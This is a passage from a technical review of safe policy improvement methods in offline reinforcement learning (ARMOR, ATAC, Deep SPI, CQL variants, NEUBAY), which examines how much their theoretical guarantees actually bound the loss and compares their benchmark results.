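A different line of work returns to robust baseline regret, the 2016 criterion that compares the new policy with the baseline inside the same model, and changes the set of models. ARMOR, from *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023), starts with a class of candidate models, such as all settings of a neural network. It keeps those that fit the data almost as well as the best one, and solves

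maximise over π the minimum over the remaining models M of ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_ref, M).

The reference policy π_ref can be the baseline or any other policy. As in the 2016 paper, the new policy can't be worse than the reference if the true model is in the uncertainty set, because the reference's improvement over itself is zero in every model.

Unlike the 2016 set, this one doesn't need counts. For a finite class of K models, the true model's log-likelihood is within log(K/δ) of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the ratio of the data's probability under a wrong model to its probability under the true model. This ratio averages at most 1 over possible data sets, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K, and a union bound over the class gives the result. For a million models and δ = 0.05, the allowed gap in log-likelihood is 16.8, whatever the number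 of states. The argument also covers successive visits by the same patient.

A model class can also encode the assumption that data about one state is evidence about others, which a rectangular set can't. In the earlier referral example, if every model in the class gives the fifty specialist units the same cure rate, the records of all 1,000 referred patients help estimate that rate, and the worst case can no longer include a separate terrible rate for each unit. But if one unit really is much worse than the others, the true model isn't in the class and the guarantee doesn't hold.

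For neural networks, the allowance is too large to exclude many models. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 settings, so log K is about 11 million. With 2,000 yes-or-no outcomes, a model that gives every patient a 50% chance of "yes" has a log-likelihood at most 1,386 below the best. That model therefore stays in the set, as does nearly every other. Finer measures of a network's complexity can give smaller allowances, but in practice people choose the allowance by hand.

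The proof also assumes that the policy class contains the reference policy and that the algorithm solves both halves of the game exactly. If the search for the worst model misses the optimum by ε₁ and the search for the best policy misses it by ε₂, the new policy may perform worse than the reference by up to ε₁ + ε₂. The game is NP-hard even for L1 sets, and ARMOR approximates the solution with gradient steps on neural networks. Nobody can measure either gap, because that would require the exact solution.

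Cheng, Xie and colleagues had removed the model altogether a year earlier, in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method, ATAC, pits a policy (the actor) against a value function f (the critic). The critic tries to make the policy look worse than the recorded actions by minimising

average of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β · (Bellman error of f),

where f(s, π) is the average value of the policy's actions in state s, and a is the action in the record. The Bellman error measures how far f is from being a consistent value function for π. The actor picks the policy for which this minimum leaves the highest first term.

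The safety argument rests on an identity. If the records follow the baseline's discounted visits, then

(1 − γ) · [ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π_b, M*)] = average of [Q_π(s, π) − Q_π(s, a)],

where Q_π is the policy's true value function. Q_π has no Bellman error, so if the critic can represent it, the critic's minimum is no higher than the true improvement times 1 − γ. The actor, for its part, can always choose the baseline, for which the average difference is zero whatever f is. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, for every β ≥ 0.

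β affects only how much the policy improves. At β = 0 the critic may ignore the dynamics entirely, and the safest reply is roughly to imitate the data. ATAC doesn't need the baseline's probabilities, since it uses only the recorded actions, but its policy class has to contain the baseline.

With finite data, the averages contain errors. At β = 0, with a million possible critics, a million possible policies, returns between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the loss to 0.1 with about ten million records in total. That number is modest for this field and does not depend on the number of states. If both players are networks with a million weights each, the same calculation gives about seven trillion records.

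### Deep SPI: small steps with a learned world model

Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound that uses the prediction error of a learned model instead of counts. Their agent has an encoder that compresses each observation, such as a game screen, into a simpler latent state. It also has a world model that predicts rewards and transitions between latent states, and a policy that chooses actions based on the latent state.

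Deep SPI learns while interacting with the environment. At each update, the agent's current policy, which has just collected fresh data, serves as the baseline. Deep SPI therefore addresses a different problem from safe improvement on a fixed batch of data, although its theorem has the same form.

Such an update can go wrong in two ways. The world model may be badly wrong in states that the current policy rarely visits, and a policy that plans with the model may choose actions that lead there. The encoder may also merge states that differ only under the new policy. Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients are allergic to a drug that its doctors almost never use. Under the usual treatment these patients do as well as everyone else, so an encoder may not separate them. The drug gains 2 for an ordinary patient and loses 200 for an allergic one. It is the right choice for 99% of patients, but giving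 it to everyone yields 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 200 = −0.02 on average.

Delgrange and colleagues limit both problems by restricting the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The largest ratio, D, must stay below 1/γ. A path of t steps can be up to Dᵗ times as likely under the new policy as under the old, which is also why importance weights explode. Discounting shrinks the path's contribution by a factor of γᵗ, so the errors along all paths have a finite sum only if γD is below 1.

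Under this condition, the true improvement is at least the improvement that the world model predicts minus

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) · (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

T is the average episode length under the current policy. L_R and L_P are the world model's average errors for rewards and transitions on data from that policy, and K measures how sharply values change between neighbouring latent states. Here the model only needs to be accurate on average, whereas classical methods need accurate estimates for every state-action pair.

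The average error must be tiny, though. With γ = 0.95, D = 1.02, twenty-step episodes, rewards between −1 and 1, exact reward predictions and a finite set of latent states (for which K is 40), ζ is about 42,000 times L_P. For the theorem to limit the loss to 1, when returns can reach 20, the model can misplace only 0.0024% of the probability on average. A policy this close to the old one can't lose more than 8 anyway, so the theorem adds no guarantee once the error exceeds about 0.02%.

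L_P is also hard to estimate in a random environment. The algorithm uses an upper bound on it, the average distance between the state that occurred and one drawn from the model. If a transition is equally likely to lead to either of two latent states, a perfect model draws the wrong one half the time. The upper bound is then 0.5, although the true error is zero.

The ratio limit makes each update small. At γ = 0.95, an action's probability can rise from 10% to only about 10.5%. With two actions, raising it from 10% to 90% takes about sixty updates. An online learner can make that many because it collects new data after each one. With a fixed batch, the guarantee covers only policies that one update can reach from the baseline.

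DeepSPI, the practical algorithm from Delgrange and colleagues, modifies PPO, a widely used method that clips its objective to remove the incentive to move action probabilities outside a chosen range. DeepSPI subtracts the world model's prediction errors from the estimated advantage of each action, so that the same clipping applies to changes in the encoder. In a small maze built like the allergy example, PPO merged the two critical cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8.

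They then tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games, which they made less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time. DeepSPI had higher overall scores than PPO and DeepMDP, which uses the same prediction errors without the clipping. Its transition model was also more accurate than DeepMDP's. A variant that trained its policy only on games simulated by its learned model had a lower median score than all three.

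These results support the design more than the theorem, because the experiments did not enforce the theorem's condition. All the methods ran with the default settings of cleanRL, a standard code library. For Atari, those include a discount factor of 0.99 and a clipping range of 0.1, which allows ratios up to 1.1. At that discount factor, the theorem requires a ratio below 1.0101, and PPO's clipping only discourages ratios above 1.1 rather than preventing them.

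### Safety theorems for conservative deep methods

Most neural methods for fixed data are "conservative": they lower the values of actions that the data don't support. The best known is conservative Q-learning, or CQL (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). While it fits its value function, CQL pushes down the values of the actions that its own policy prefers and pushes up those of the recorded actions, with a strength α. Its paper includes a theorem on "ζ-safe policy improvement" over π̂_b, the baseline as estimated from the data, with

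ζ = 2 · (C_r/(1 − γ) + γR_max C_P/(1 − γ)²) · E[√(|A|/N(s)) · √(D(s) + 1)] − (predicted improvement).

N(s) is the number of records in state s, and E averages over the states that the new policy visits in M̂. D(s) measures how far the policy departs from π̂_b and is zero if the two match. C_r and C_P are unspecified constants for the errors in rewards and transitions.

In a small finite model, an analyst can compute all of this. Weissman's inequality gives C_P, which is about 7 for 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1. With known rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, the first part of ζ is then at least 10,600/√N(s) if every state has the same count. No policy can lose more than 40 here, so the bound rules out no possible loss until each state has about 70,000 records. Limiting the loss to 1 takes 112 million records per state, unless the predicted improvement is large.

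The theorem describes a tabular algorithm related to CQL, and its bound is never informative in the problems for which people use CQL. With continuous states, N(s) is at most 1, and Weissman's inequality gives no finite constant. CQL also doesn't build M̂, so there is no predicted improvement to subtract.

A 2026 successor has a cleaner-looking result. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace CQL's one-step targets with returns over several recorded steps. Because the recorded actions are the baseline's, the fitted values belong to a mixture that follows π̂_b with weight λ and the learned policy π with weight 1 − λ. Their theorem puts the mixture's true return at no less than

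ρ(π̂_b, M*) + (α(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)) · E[D(s)].

The second term is never negative, so the mixture appears to be safe without any ζ. The reasoning is that the algorithm maximises return minus a penalty and the estimated baseline incurs no penalty, so the selected policy's return must exceed the baseline's by at least the selected policy's penalty.

But this version leaves out sampling error, which is the main difficulty of learning from fixed data. Kim and Oh also give versions that include it, based on L1 errors of the form C/√N(s, a) with unspecified constants. They say α should be large enough for the penalty to exceed the sampling error, but that may be impossible because a larger α also keeps the policy closer to the baseline.

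Suppose the baseline splits patients evenly between two treatments with estimated cure rates of 40% and 60%. Moving a share x of patients to the better treatment adds 0.2x to the estimated cure rate and incurs a penalty of 4αx². At α = 0.05, the best policy gives everyone the better treatment, with a penalty of 5 percentage points. At α = 0.5, it moves only 5% of patients, with a penalty of half a point. The penalty equals α below α = 0.05 and shrinks as α rises above it, so it never exceeds 5 points. If the sampling error is larger than that, no α makes the guarantee hold.

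The comparison is also with the estimated baseline, which can be worse than the true one. The theorem applies to the mixture, but the published algorithm trains the network for π and never builds the mixture.

The experiments are more encouraging. Kim and Oh used D4RL, a collection of fixed data sets mostly from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On 15 locomotion data sets, their method averaged 83.5, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 49.6 for simple imitation of the data. Across all 29 tasks, its mean score was below imitation's only once, by 0.1 points. But each task has a single data set, and the five runs per task differ only in the randomness of training, so the results can't show how often the method would fail on a new data set, which is what δ refers to.

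Other recent theorems do not bound the true improvement. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that each round of its algorithm raises the policy's worst-case return over a set of models. The algorithm would not be safe even if it started from the baseline. In the referral example, stopping all referrals raises the worst-case cure rate but lowers the true one. In practice the set is a handful of trained networks, all of which may be wrong. The method did well on most D4RL data sets. On expert data for one robot it scored 90.7, roughly what imitation achieves.

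*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* gives a lower bound on the improvement after several small policy updates, but the bound subtracts 2ε, where ε is the learned critic's largest error on the policies produced along the way. This error can't be determined from the data. The bound also applies to the average value of the policy's actions in recorded states rather than to the return. The paper's experiments show why ε matters. With looser limits on how far the policy could move, the one-step version scored below 20 in 54% of the combinations of task and setting, and a four-step version did so in 25%.

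### The case against guarding against the worst

Ni and colleagues question the premise that a learner with fixed data should be pessimistic. They propose using a policy that can adapt after deployment, based on what has happened so far, to maximise the average return over plausible models, weighted by their posterior probability.

They illustrate the idea with a choice between two slot machines. All the data come from the first, which pays out half the time, and nobody has tried the second. A sufficiently pessimistic learner plays the first machine forever, while the Bayesian learner tries the second for a while and then settles on whichever seems better.

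One simple rule for 100 plays is to try the new machine ten times and stay with it only if it pays out at least six times. If the new machine pays 90% of the time, the average payout rises from 0.5 to about 0.9. If it never pays, the ten trials lose five payouts on average, and the average payout falls to 0.45. No other payout rate leads to a larger expected loss, so the rule meets the baseline promise with ζ = 0.05 per play, without any prior records of the new machine.

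This works because the policy is given the results of its own trials and no trial can do lasting damage. In safe policy improvement, usually neither condition holds. If the machines are medical treatments, for example, each of the ten trials is run on a patient, who could suffer lasting harm.

Scaling the idea up brings back the overestimated values that pessimism was meant to control. Ni and colleagues address this by simulating many more steps. When a learner simulates H steps and then relies on its value function, any error in that function is multiplied by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. Model errors build up over long simulations, so their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. In most tasks, simulations ran for several hundred steps.

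The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method that Ni and colleagues cite for each group of tasks. For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best conservative method they cite that also learns a model.

| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
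| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best mean on 7 of the 33 data sets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality data sets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality data sets with moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 data sets with narrow coverage, which are the closest to data from a clinic whose doctors mostly do the same thing.

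Adding a small penalty for uncertainty left the locomotion average unchanged at 80.4, while a strong penalty lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between data sets, however. On one narrow data set for a hopping robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty, about the same as imitation, and 105.8 with one. In AntMaze, every penalty made the results worse.

NEUBAY departs from caution less than Ni and colleagues argue, because stopping simulations where the models disagree is also cautious. When Ni and colleagues relied on much shorter simulations, the locomotion average dropped sharply to 22.5 because the learner overestimated its values. The full method's results also vary widely between runs. On one data set the mean was 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5, which a user who cares about the worst runs could hardly accept. The researchers suggest restoring the penalties where safety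 is critical.
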